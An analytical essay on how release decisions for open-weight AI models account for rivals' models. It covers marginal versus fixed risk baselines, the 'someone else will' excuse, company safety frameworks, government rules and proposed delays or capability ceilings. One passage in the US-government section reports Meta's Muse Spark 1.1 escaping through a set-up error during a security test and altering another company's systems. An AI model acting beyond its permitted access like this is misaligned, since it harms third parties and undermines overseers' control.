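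Harm may not rise in proportion to test scores. If each release is 5 per cent better than the last, and some kind of attack becomes possible at 1.5 times the original level, the ninth release is the first to make that attack possible. An assessor who compares it only with the eighth sees the same 5 per cent gain as before and has no reason to block it.

The rule is also easy to get round. As *marginal risk is bs* points out, developers can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A developer with a model 20 per cent better than any open rival could publish three weaker versions first, a week apart, and then the full model, and every release would comply. Limiting the increase per year instead of per release would prevent this, if the limit covered all developers together.

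Open models make the problem worse because they stay in the baseline permanently, even if releasing them was a mistake. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes judging each open release against the previous one as a "slippery slope."

Relative standards can work well where new systems replace old ones. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. Operators eventually retire old trains, so replacing them with trains that are at least as safe makes the whole railway safer over time. Old open models, however, stay in use alongside new ones.

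The alternative is to compare against a fixed date or a fixed level of harm. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. Under the 5 per cent rule, a developer could describe the fifteenth model as 5 per cent riskier than its rivals or 108 per cent riskier than the starting point, and a reader needs both figures.

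The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends deciding how much risk is tolerable before measuring added risk. Other industries have done this under competitive pressure. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed methods of risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which is roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life, and this limit does not depend on how safe other countries' reactors are.

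Fixed limits have drawbacks, though. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that they could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges that moving baselines may allow "risk creep". A fixed limit can also become too strict if defences improve. Raising the limit would be reasonable if hospitals had secured their networks, for example, but a rival's release is not evidence that they have.

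Comparing a model with existing models can give a different picture from comparing it with human experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do on one biology test, but the best models on that test, open and closed, were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls the comparison with existing models "a moving target". Gpt-oss itself became one of those existing models on release, and within weeks, the article reports, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

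### When each developer cites the other

A developer may justify releasing a model by pointing to a competitor's release that hasn't happened yet. Suppose two companies have equivalent models, releasing either or both would lead to 60 extra break-ins in total, and each company will publish only if it expects to add no more than 15. If each thinks the other has a 70 per cent chance of publishing, its own release would add 18 break-ins in expectation, so neither publishes. If each puts the chance at 80 per cent, the figure falls to 12 and both publish.

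A rumour that shifted both estimates by ten percentage points could therefore cause all 60 break-ins. Afterwards each company could say it had correctly forecast the other's release, but that wouldn't show the release was inevitable, since each published only because it expected the other to.

Khlaaf and Myers West see the same pattern in military AI, where developers cite a race with China to justify weaker safety standards. They think this could leave the US less secure, which the race was supposed to prevent. The reasoning about the timing of open releases is similar, and similarly hard to check from outside, though their paper does not cover it.

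One way to check is to ask whether the rival would still publish if this developer announced that it would not. The answer is clearly yes for a model that people can already download, and almost as clearly yes for one with a firm public release date. Moonshot, for instance, had scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights in advance, so another company could reasonably have counted on it. A general belief that "the Chinese labs" or "the Americans" will publish soon is much weaker evidence. Some developers do respond to what others publish, as Baidu did when it moved to open models after DeepSeek's success.

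### Responsibility when someone else would have acted

People used the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" long before AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his main example, a scientist considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but knows that another applicant would otherwise take the job. Glover thinks people who judge actions by their consequences will find the excuse hard to answer.

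Glover distinguishes between doing a little harm and making no difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they return a week later, and this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, though the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch.

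This principle applies to the 5 per cent rule, where many small increases add up. It doesn't apply to the five developers, because a model is either public or not, and releases after the first change nothing. Glover compares such cases to an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won doesn't change the result.

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover rejects it. If "the same" means taking the job when someone else would take it anyway, the answer is the same as before. If "the same" omits that detail, the question can lead to terrible decisions, such as one country disarming while its enemies keep their weapons.

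Glover finds the argument from side effects more promising. The scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, and refusing on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable. Side effects can also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling. Glover calls these spirals. Similarly, a well-known AI developer that publishes a risky model may make the next developer more willing to do the same. But Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the question, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to take the job.

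The philosopher Derek Parfit tried to answer the excuse. According to the abstract of *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. On this view, each of the five developers could be acting wrongly. But Parfit withdrew the idea in the draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine" and that there was never any need to appeal to what people do together.

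The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's earlier view, but suggests that people's intentions can make such acts wrong. A developer who publishes a model so that hospitals can run it privately might then differ morally from one who publishes to profit from criminals, even if the consequences are the same. Intentions are a poor guide to whether the public is safe, but they may matter when deciding who should pay for the harm.

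Courts sometimes hold a company liable even when the harm would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines over a career, when exposure at any two would have caused a fatal cancer. No single company's precautions would have saved the worker, yet some legal systems would hold all five liable. They raise this as a possible risk for AI companies, not as settled law.

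People seem to behave worse when they think that others will act anyway, reasoning that Falk and Szech (2016) call "replacement logic". In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people money to agree to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups, because each member could expect someone else to agree. Even if each person had only a one in five chance of agreeing, all eight would refuse just 17 per cent of the time.

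People also assign less responsibility to someone who is easy to replace. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants judged how responsible someone was for a shared result, such as building a ship. They held a carpenter less responsible when other carpenters could have stepped in. The experiments measured opinions about successes, so they cannot show that replaceable people deserve less blame for harm. They do suggest that a developer with many rivals will easily believe the excuse that someone else would have done the same, and easily persuade others of it.

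The strongest reply for the developer is that refusing to release the model has real downsides and may do little except make the company feel better about itself. A company that withholds its model gives up customers and influence, and outside researchers lose a tool. A less careful company may then publish an equivalent, perhaps without removing dangerous material from the training data, and the break-ins may happen anyway.

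This argument works well for a small developer whose rivals have already announced their release dates. It is much weaker for one of the few companies that can build an open model near the frontier, because if that company refuses to release, there may be no substitute for months, and its competitors are watching what it does. Such a company could also commit to holding back only if others do, which is a smaller sacrifice than refusing alone.

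### Where the risk goes

People will misuse a model less if its developer withholds it or it becomes obsolete. This may reduce total harm or only move the harm elsewhere.

Risk is most likely to move to another developer, perhaps in another country. Ordinary users already switch easily. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. Misuse is harder to count, and a single company's threat report cannot show whether risk has moved or disappeared. If attacks using one model fell while attacks using its rivals rose by as much, the risk would have moved. If total attacks fell, and criminals who lost access did not turn up using something else, some of the risk would have disappeared.

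Risk can also move to a later date. If a developer withholds a model and six months pass without harm, the risk may have fallen or the harm may only have been delayed. A better test is to compare how vulnerable the targets are on the day the developer could have published the model and on the day a substitute arrives. If the same share of servers is still unpatched and the same share of DNA companies still fails to check its orders, the delay has only postponed the harm. If those shares have fallen, the delay has reduced the risk somewhat.

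Attackers may also turn from well-defended organisations to those that patch slowly. Suppose criminals break into 60 large firms and 40 small ones each month. The large firms then improve their defences, and the figures change to 15 and 70. Break-ins at large firms have fallen by 75 per cent, but the total has fallen only from 100 to 85, because two-thirds of the break-ins that large firms avoided have moved to small ones. To detect this, investigators need figures for all victims, broken down by size and by the age of their software. Small firms are less likely to report attacks, so the published figures would probably exaggerate the improvement.

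If good open models become scarce, some attackers will try to steal closed ones or misuse them through false accounts. More stolen weights, higher prices for stolen accounts and more attempts to trick closed models would be evidence of this. A rise in the number of banned accounts would be ambiguous, because companies may have become better at catching misuse. A shift from open models to false accounts would still make people safer, because a company can cut off an attacker who uses its closed model, but not a thief who has the weights.

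### Whether China will keep publishing

The argument that substitutes are inevitable depends heavily on China, whose companies build most of the leading open models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall quotes, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere once models are freely available. He may be right about existing models, but future ones depend on decisions the Chinese government has not finalized.

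Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China could certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, so he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees because the phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates modern language models, and because the same speech called for security and control.

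China has benefited from openness so far. Open models have brought Chinese technology into companies worldwide, attracted investors and talent to start-ups, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. They also let others supply the computing, which helps companies short of chips. These reasons to keep publishing could weaken if Chinese companies got more chips or enough paying customers.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will end the policy, because the authorities already monitor the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese people, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to end it. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, expects that China may find open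 models too dangerous to release as their risks approach those of Mythos.

Chinese labs have continued to release model weights since Webster's article appeared on 17 August. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a much stronger hacking model, about a week later, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These releases suggest that openness will continue, but officials might still change their minds after a serious attack on a Chinese bank or ministry.

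One government's decision could therefore remove several expected substitutes at once. The earlier calculation assumed that they arrive independently, which understates the chance of a long wait. Suppose an equal model will arrive in six months if China keeps allowing releases but in 24 if it stops, and there is a one in five chance it stops. The average wait is then 9.6 months. In the example of ten break-ins a month, a release adds an expected 96 break-ins, but a developer who ignores the chance that China stops releases would estimate only 60.

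Under a Chinese ban, some substitutes would still come from elsewhere. In early December, Amazon's Ergo trailed the closed frontier by nearly three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If Ergo is a fair guide to the models that would remain, losing the Chinese models would lengthen the lag by about that much at first, and perhaps by more later, because some American developers build on Chinese models. The ban would slow the spread of new abilities considerably but not stop it, and it would not affect the copies people already have.

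### Benefits accumulate too

Defenders also download open models. Providers of closed models sometimes give special access to researchers who work on defence, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge quoted by Hall, says academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. Defenders need to understand attacks to stop them, and an open model lets these academics work without asking permission.

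Open releases also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, argued that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". Many signatories profit when more people run AI on their own or rented machines, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. A hospital that can switch among five open models is better protected from a supplier's outage, price rise or policy change than one that depends on a single company. The fourth and fifth equivalent releases therefore have some value to the hospital that can switch, even though they add no new ability.

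Open models can strengthen both attackers and defenders, and small differences in who benefits more can add up to a large effect over many releases. Suppose harm depends on the ratio of attackers' ability to defenders' ability, and each release improves attackers' ability by 5 per cent.

| Improvement in defenders' ability per release | Harm after 15 releases, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 4% | 15% higher |
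| 5% | Unchanged |
| 6% | 13% lower |

Attackers' ability doubles in every row, so a rising baseline of ability does not by itself prove that people are in more danger. Nobody has measured these rates, and they must differ between kinds of misuse. Defenders could plausibly outpace attackers on software that defenders update quickly, but probably not on sexual images or biological weapons, where better models help defenders much less.

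## How release rules account for what is already available

Developers and governments must decide on releases without knowing those rates. Some use an absolute test, which depends only on what a model can do, while others use a marginal test, which depends on how much danger the model adds to what people can already get. Many combine the two, for instance by setting a fixed level of danger and relaxing precautions if a rival has already passed it.

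Whether a model passes can depend on whether the test is absolute or marginal. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that completes 55 per cent fails the absolute test, but passes a marginal test if people can already download one that completes 54 per cent. A model that completes 45 per cent passes the absolute test, but might fail a marginal one if the best open model completes only 20 per cent.

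### Company policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published policies for managing severe risks. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all take other developers' models into account, but under different conditions.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines both tests. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide. Because that date is fixed, new releases cannot raise the baseline. OpenAI also treats publishing weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, even if it already offers the same model as a service.

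A High model needs strong safeguards before release. The main ones OpenAI describes are refusals that resist tricks, monitoring of users, and access only for trusted people. None of these works well on a downloaded copy, so a High model could hardly qualify for open release. OpenAI published gpt-oss only after concluding it was below High.

The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release, so an expected release does not count. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when OpenAI introduced it.

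The condition about stronger safeguards would rarely allow OpenAI to publish weights. If a rival's dangerous model is already open, OpenAI could hardly publish a comparable model with better protection unless it had removed dangerous knowledge in a way users could not reverse. But OpenAI also lets its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether a product's safeguards are sufficient, and it attaches none of these conditions to that decision.

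OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That rating was in practice an absolute test, since it depended on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems and required stronger safeguards whatever OpenAI's rivals had released.

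#### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets looser conditions. A model that reaches a dangerous capability level can still be acceptable to release, partly because of what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

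When Google relies on a rival's model to justify a release, its framework does not require a public announcement or better safeguards than the rival's. A rival's carelessness can therefore make a Google release more acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, kept these provisions and added a set of capability levels to catch significant risks earlier. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. That weakness matters most for a test that requires Google to weigh benefits against risks, because outsiders have no number to check the result against.

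#### Anthropic

Anthropic changed its approach most in 2026. In February, it released version 3.0 of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), which dropped its promise to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, justifies this by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

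Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by comparing its models with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the risk report, but when the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its contribution to them is small.

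Much depends on the word "unavoidably", which clearly covers a model that anyone can already download, but not one that a rival might publish.

Another provision depends on how far competitors lag behind Anthropic. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If competitors were four months behind, the delay might last only four months, even if the safety work needed a year.

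*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that admitting such limits is better than retaining promises that a company will not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

#### Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focused on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. This standard makes it hard to justify stopping a release. If two developers have equally dangerous models and one publishes first, the other's model no longer uniquely enables anything. OpenAI, which says Meta's framework helped inform its own criteria, avoided much of this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

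Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* reports that Meta assessed its Muse Spark model under a newer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In August 2026, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Kimi K3 was already available, so a rule that blocked only models posing unique harm would have blocked very little.

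### Government rules

In its 2024 report, the NTIA compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology. It recommended that the US government collect evidence and watch for signs of danger instead of immediately restricting open weights. The government could still act later, but not against models already in circulation.

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights, as Just Security and the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* note. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

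#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In Toner's terms this is a frontier target. A model can stop meeting the definition because other models have improved, even though it is as dangerous as before. The Act partly compensates by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such capabilities, and this threshold does not rise automatically. A model that poses systemic risk remains subject to these duties even if its weights are published.

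The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a document companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It allows for depreciation unusually directly, by dropping its requirements for protecting a model against theft once a more capable model is available to download. This makes sense when the open model is better at every dangerous task, because a thief would gain nothing. But a closed model could be worse overall and still be better at designing a virus, so the comparison needs to cover dangerous abilities separately.

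The code also lets companies do less testing of a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The company must have good reason to consider the reference model's risks acceptable. Unlike Google's policy, the code therefore does not let a company use a careless rival's release as an excuse. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets the EU code and California's law on frontier AI, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

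#### The United States and China

The Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026 but disclosed little about it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the review "apparently excludes open weight models" and argues that this would be a mistake. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a set-up error during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this was no reason to test that version less.

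Testers can remove an open model's safeguards and measure what it can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers people who defend the exclusion by saying that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, but this reply is weak because the company that runs a closed model can notice and respond.

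China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the ministry issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

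China's exemption for public technology is easier to justify than the reported American one. Controlling a model that thousands of people already have would achieve little, because a licence cannot recall it. The American review apparently leaves out new open-weight models as well as old ones, but a new model is still private until its developer publishes it, and a review before then could prevent harm.

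### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The argument that a capability is already available can also help a closed developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

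The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that the capability that prompted it was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company also warned that the precedent could stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

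Anthropic was making a marginal-risk argument. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 would protect few people and take the model away from every legitimate customer. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as evidence that American models were unreliable. The restriction may therefore have sent some users to a model that nobody could supervise.

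The argument had limits. GPT-5.5 was a closed model with its own safeguards, so Anthropic needed to show that attackers could get equivalent help despite them. The government could also have restricted GPT-5.5. A government can withdraw an ability by acting against all the companies that offer it, but only while every model with that ability is closed.

The shutdown was temporary, and by 5 August Willison was writing about a game he had made with Fable 5. A government can lift a mistaken order against a closed model within weeks, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

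### The dispute of July 2026

Six weeks after the order, the technology industry's debate had shifted to open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, and Kimi K3's performance had alarmed Silicon Valley. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter on 24 July urging the US government not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and the letter eventually had 235 signatories.

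The companies also warned against dependence on a few suppliers and argued that open weights make AI safer because many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop better safeguards. They defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, accused it of trying to cripple open source, and the investor Bill Gurley pointed out that open models compete with Anthropic's business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate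 US businesses".

Amodei instead called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because it would benefit too.

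The two sides agreed that open models bring competition and give customers more control, but disagreed about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release.

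The letter makes a good point about software, since outside researchers do find flaws that a developer misses. It is much less convincing about biology, where defences take far longer to build.

Amodei did not specify in his proposal what test result would count as a failure, or whether that would depend on rivals' models. A test can show that a model gives novices useful help with a virus, but not how soon another developer will publish an equally capable model. Amodei also did not explain what would happen to a model that failed. MacCarthy, by contrast, argues that safety reviews need a ban on dangerous models that fail them. Such a rule would stop developers from publishing models that failed, without banning open weights as a category.

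### Legal and practical limits

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedent concerns encryption. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, to get the State Department's permission to publish an encryption algorithm, and it refused. He sued, and a district court held that both his paper and his source code were protected speech, as an essay in Lawfare recounts.

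People can read the language Bernstein's source code was written in, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in the same way. One Lawfare essay argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. Another argues that language models have a strong claim to protection because they are models of human expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing system from the start.

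American courts have generally expected licensing systems for speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Speed matters even more for model weights because they depreciate so fast. A developer who wins a case after 18 months gains little if equal models appeared after six. A government that wants its rule to survive in court therefore has good reason to set deadlines in weeks.

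A country's laws also have limited reach abroad. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop legitimate American users from using a model while bad actors abroad could still download it. MacCarthy answers that people usually get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and often run them on American cloud services, both of which US law can reach. He compares a ban to gun control, which can make people safer even if some criminals keep their guns.

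The comparison is imperfect because files are easy to copy. But a ban would be much more effective for the largest models, which few people can run without renting chips, than for a small model that runs on a gaming card. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### Four ways to build speed into a decision

A rule can account for depreciation by setting a waiting period, giving defenders a head start, requiring particular defences to be in place first, or keeping the limit fixed regardless of what rivals release. Each of these approaches requires different evidence.

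| Rule | What someone must measure | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay after a closed equivalent appears | When a closed model first had the same dangerous ability | Government testers such as CAISI and AISI |
| Early access for defenders | How many flaws defenders have fixed, and how many users have the fixes | Software makers and national cybersecurity agencies |
| Release once stated defences are in place | Whether each defence works, for example by placing test orders with DNA companies | Independent auditors |
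| Capability ceiling whatever rivals do | The most a skilled attacker could get from the model after further training | Government or private testers with access to the weights |

#### A fixed delay

A rule could require developers to wait six months after a closed model first reaches a dangerous level of capability before they publish an open-weight model of equal capability. Defenders would know how long they had to prepare, and officials would not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

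Officials would still have to decide which closed model was the equivalent. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above GPT-5.4, from March 2026, on Epoch AI's hacking index, but Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. Z.ai could have published the weights in September if testers had matched GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.4, but would have had to wait until 7 October, six weeks after the actual release, if they had matched it with Mythos Preview.

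The rule also needs to specify what starts the waiting period. If it starts when a closed model is sold publicly, a company that gives its best model only to selected partners could hold back open rivals indefinitely. And if an open developer reaches a dangerous level of capability first, the waiting period never starts, so the rule needs a separate procedure for that case.

A required six-month delay would have no effect if open models already trailed the frontier by eight months. If they trailed by only two months, it would hold each one back for another four. A shorter lag therefore makes the rule more useful but also gives developers more reason to break it. If one foreign company ignored the rule, developers who obeyed it would keep waiting after the delay had stopped protecting anyone.

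Legitimate users would always be at least six months behind on the restricted abilities. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time applied to those abilities, closed models could handle tasks more than three times as long as open models could. Customers who can use a closed service would lose little, but a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere would have to use an older model.

#### Early access for defenders

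In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window" and says it wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before hacking abilities are widely available. To support this, it committed $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

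Open developers can do something similar before they publish, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3. But the number of weeks before publication is a poor measure of success, because defenders may spend them waiting for access or sorting through reports. A better rule would require evidence that users had received the fixes.

A shorter lag reduces the head start but not the time repairs take. Suppose defenders take four months on average to find, fix and update a vulnerable system, and each unrepaired system has the same chance of being fixed every day.

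| Head start (illustrative) | Systems still vulnerable at the end |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 17% |
| 4 months | 37% |
| 2 months | 61% |
| 2 weeks | 89% |

To leave only 17 per cent of systems vulnerable after a two-month head start, a developer would have to help defenders work three and a half times as fast. Funding maintainers might speed up that work more than another month of access to the model would.

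Under this approach, most legitimate users have only a short wait, but it is harder on those who are not selected. Large companies with security teams are easy to identify as defenders, but a volunteer who maintains a small program or a student who studies attacks may never be invited. An independent body could choose the participants to keep the developer from favouring its customers.

#### Release once defences are in place

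A developer could instead publish the weights once certain defences are in place, whatever the date. For a model that helps with biology, it might wait until auditors found that nearly all DNA companies rejected dangerous test orders. For a hacking model, it might wait until 95 per cent of users of certain programs had installed a particular set of fixes. Of the four rules, this one makes the best use of a delay, because waiting six months does not by itself make an unprepared world safer.

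While one developer withholds a model until defences are ready, others may release an equal one. Suppose the defences will take exactly 12 months. If substitutes take 24 months to arrive on average, there is a 61 per cent chance that the defences will be ready first. If substitutes take six months on average, the chance falls to 14 per cent, and in most cases the developer would still be withholding its model when people could already download an equal one.

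If a rival released the weights of an apparently comparable model, a sensible rule would require a new review before a developer could release its own. Automatic permission would reward whichever company published first, and each developer could wait for another to break any agreement to withhold weights. During the review, the developer would have to show that the rival model was a substitute for its own on the dangerous task, for the people likely to attempt it.

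Legitimate users would face a wait with no fixed end, and neither they nor the developer could do much to shorten it. A few careless DNA companies might delay a model useful to thousands of laboratories. Officials who disliked open models could also keep adding conditions. A final date for review would limit both problems, but would sometimes allow a release before the defences were ready.

Governments could pay developers to meet the conditions. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise to buy American open models that meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He opposes a ban because it would leave the world market for open models to China. His plan would give developers a reason to build safeguards that users cannot easily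 remove, but it depends on someone finding a way to do so.

#### A ceiling that rivals cannot raise

Under a capability ceiling, nobody may publish a model that exceeds a stated level of danger, even if an equal model is already available. Of the four rules, this is the only one whose written limit stays the same after a careless release. It also prevents a series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, from passing that limit, and it does not require anyone to predict a rival's plans.

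It is hard to set the ceiling low enough to allow for later improvement, such as the jump from 24 to 54 per cent on ExploitBench between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A 40 per cent ceiling that applied only to the released version would have permitted GLM-5.2, while a 20 per cent ceiling would have blocked it, along with all its harmless uses. Testers would have to spend heavily on further training to find out how much GLM-5.2's score could rise, and they might still miss a method that someone found later.

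A shorter lag does not change the ceiling, but it makes the ceiling harder for one company to keep. If rivals exceed the ceiling within two months, the company protects people for only those two months and keeps losing customers afterwards. Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning its own absolute commitment in February. A ceiling that applied to every developer would avoid this problem, but it would need China's agreement. Amodei and MacCarthy both think narrow cooperation on shared dangers is possible. Hedlin adds that the US would be more credible in such talks if it had leading open models of its own to restrict.

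Of these rules, this one burdens legitimate users most because the restriction has no end date. They could use a model above the ceiling only through a company that controls it, on that company's terms and at its prices. A regulator could reduce the burden by applying the ceiling only to specific abilities, so that a model with weak biology skills could still be excellent at translation or accounting. It could also raise the ceiling when auditors confirmed that defences had improved.
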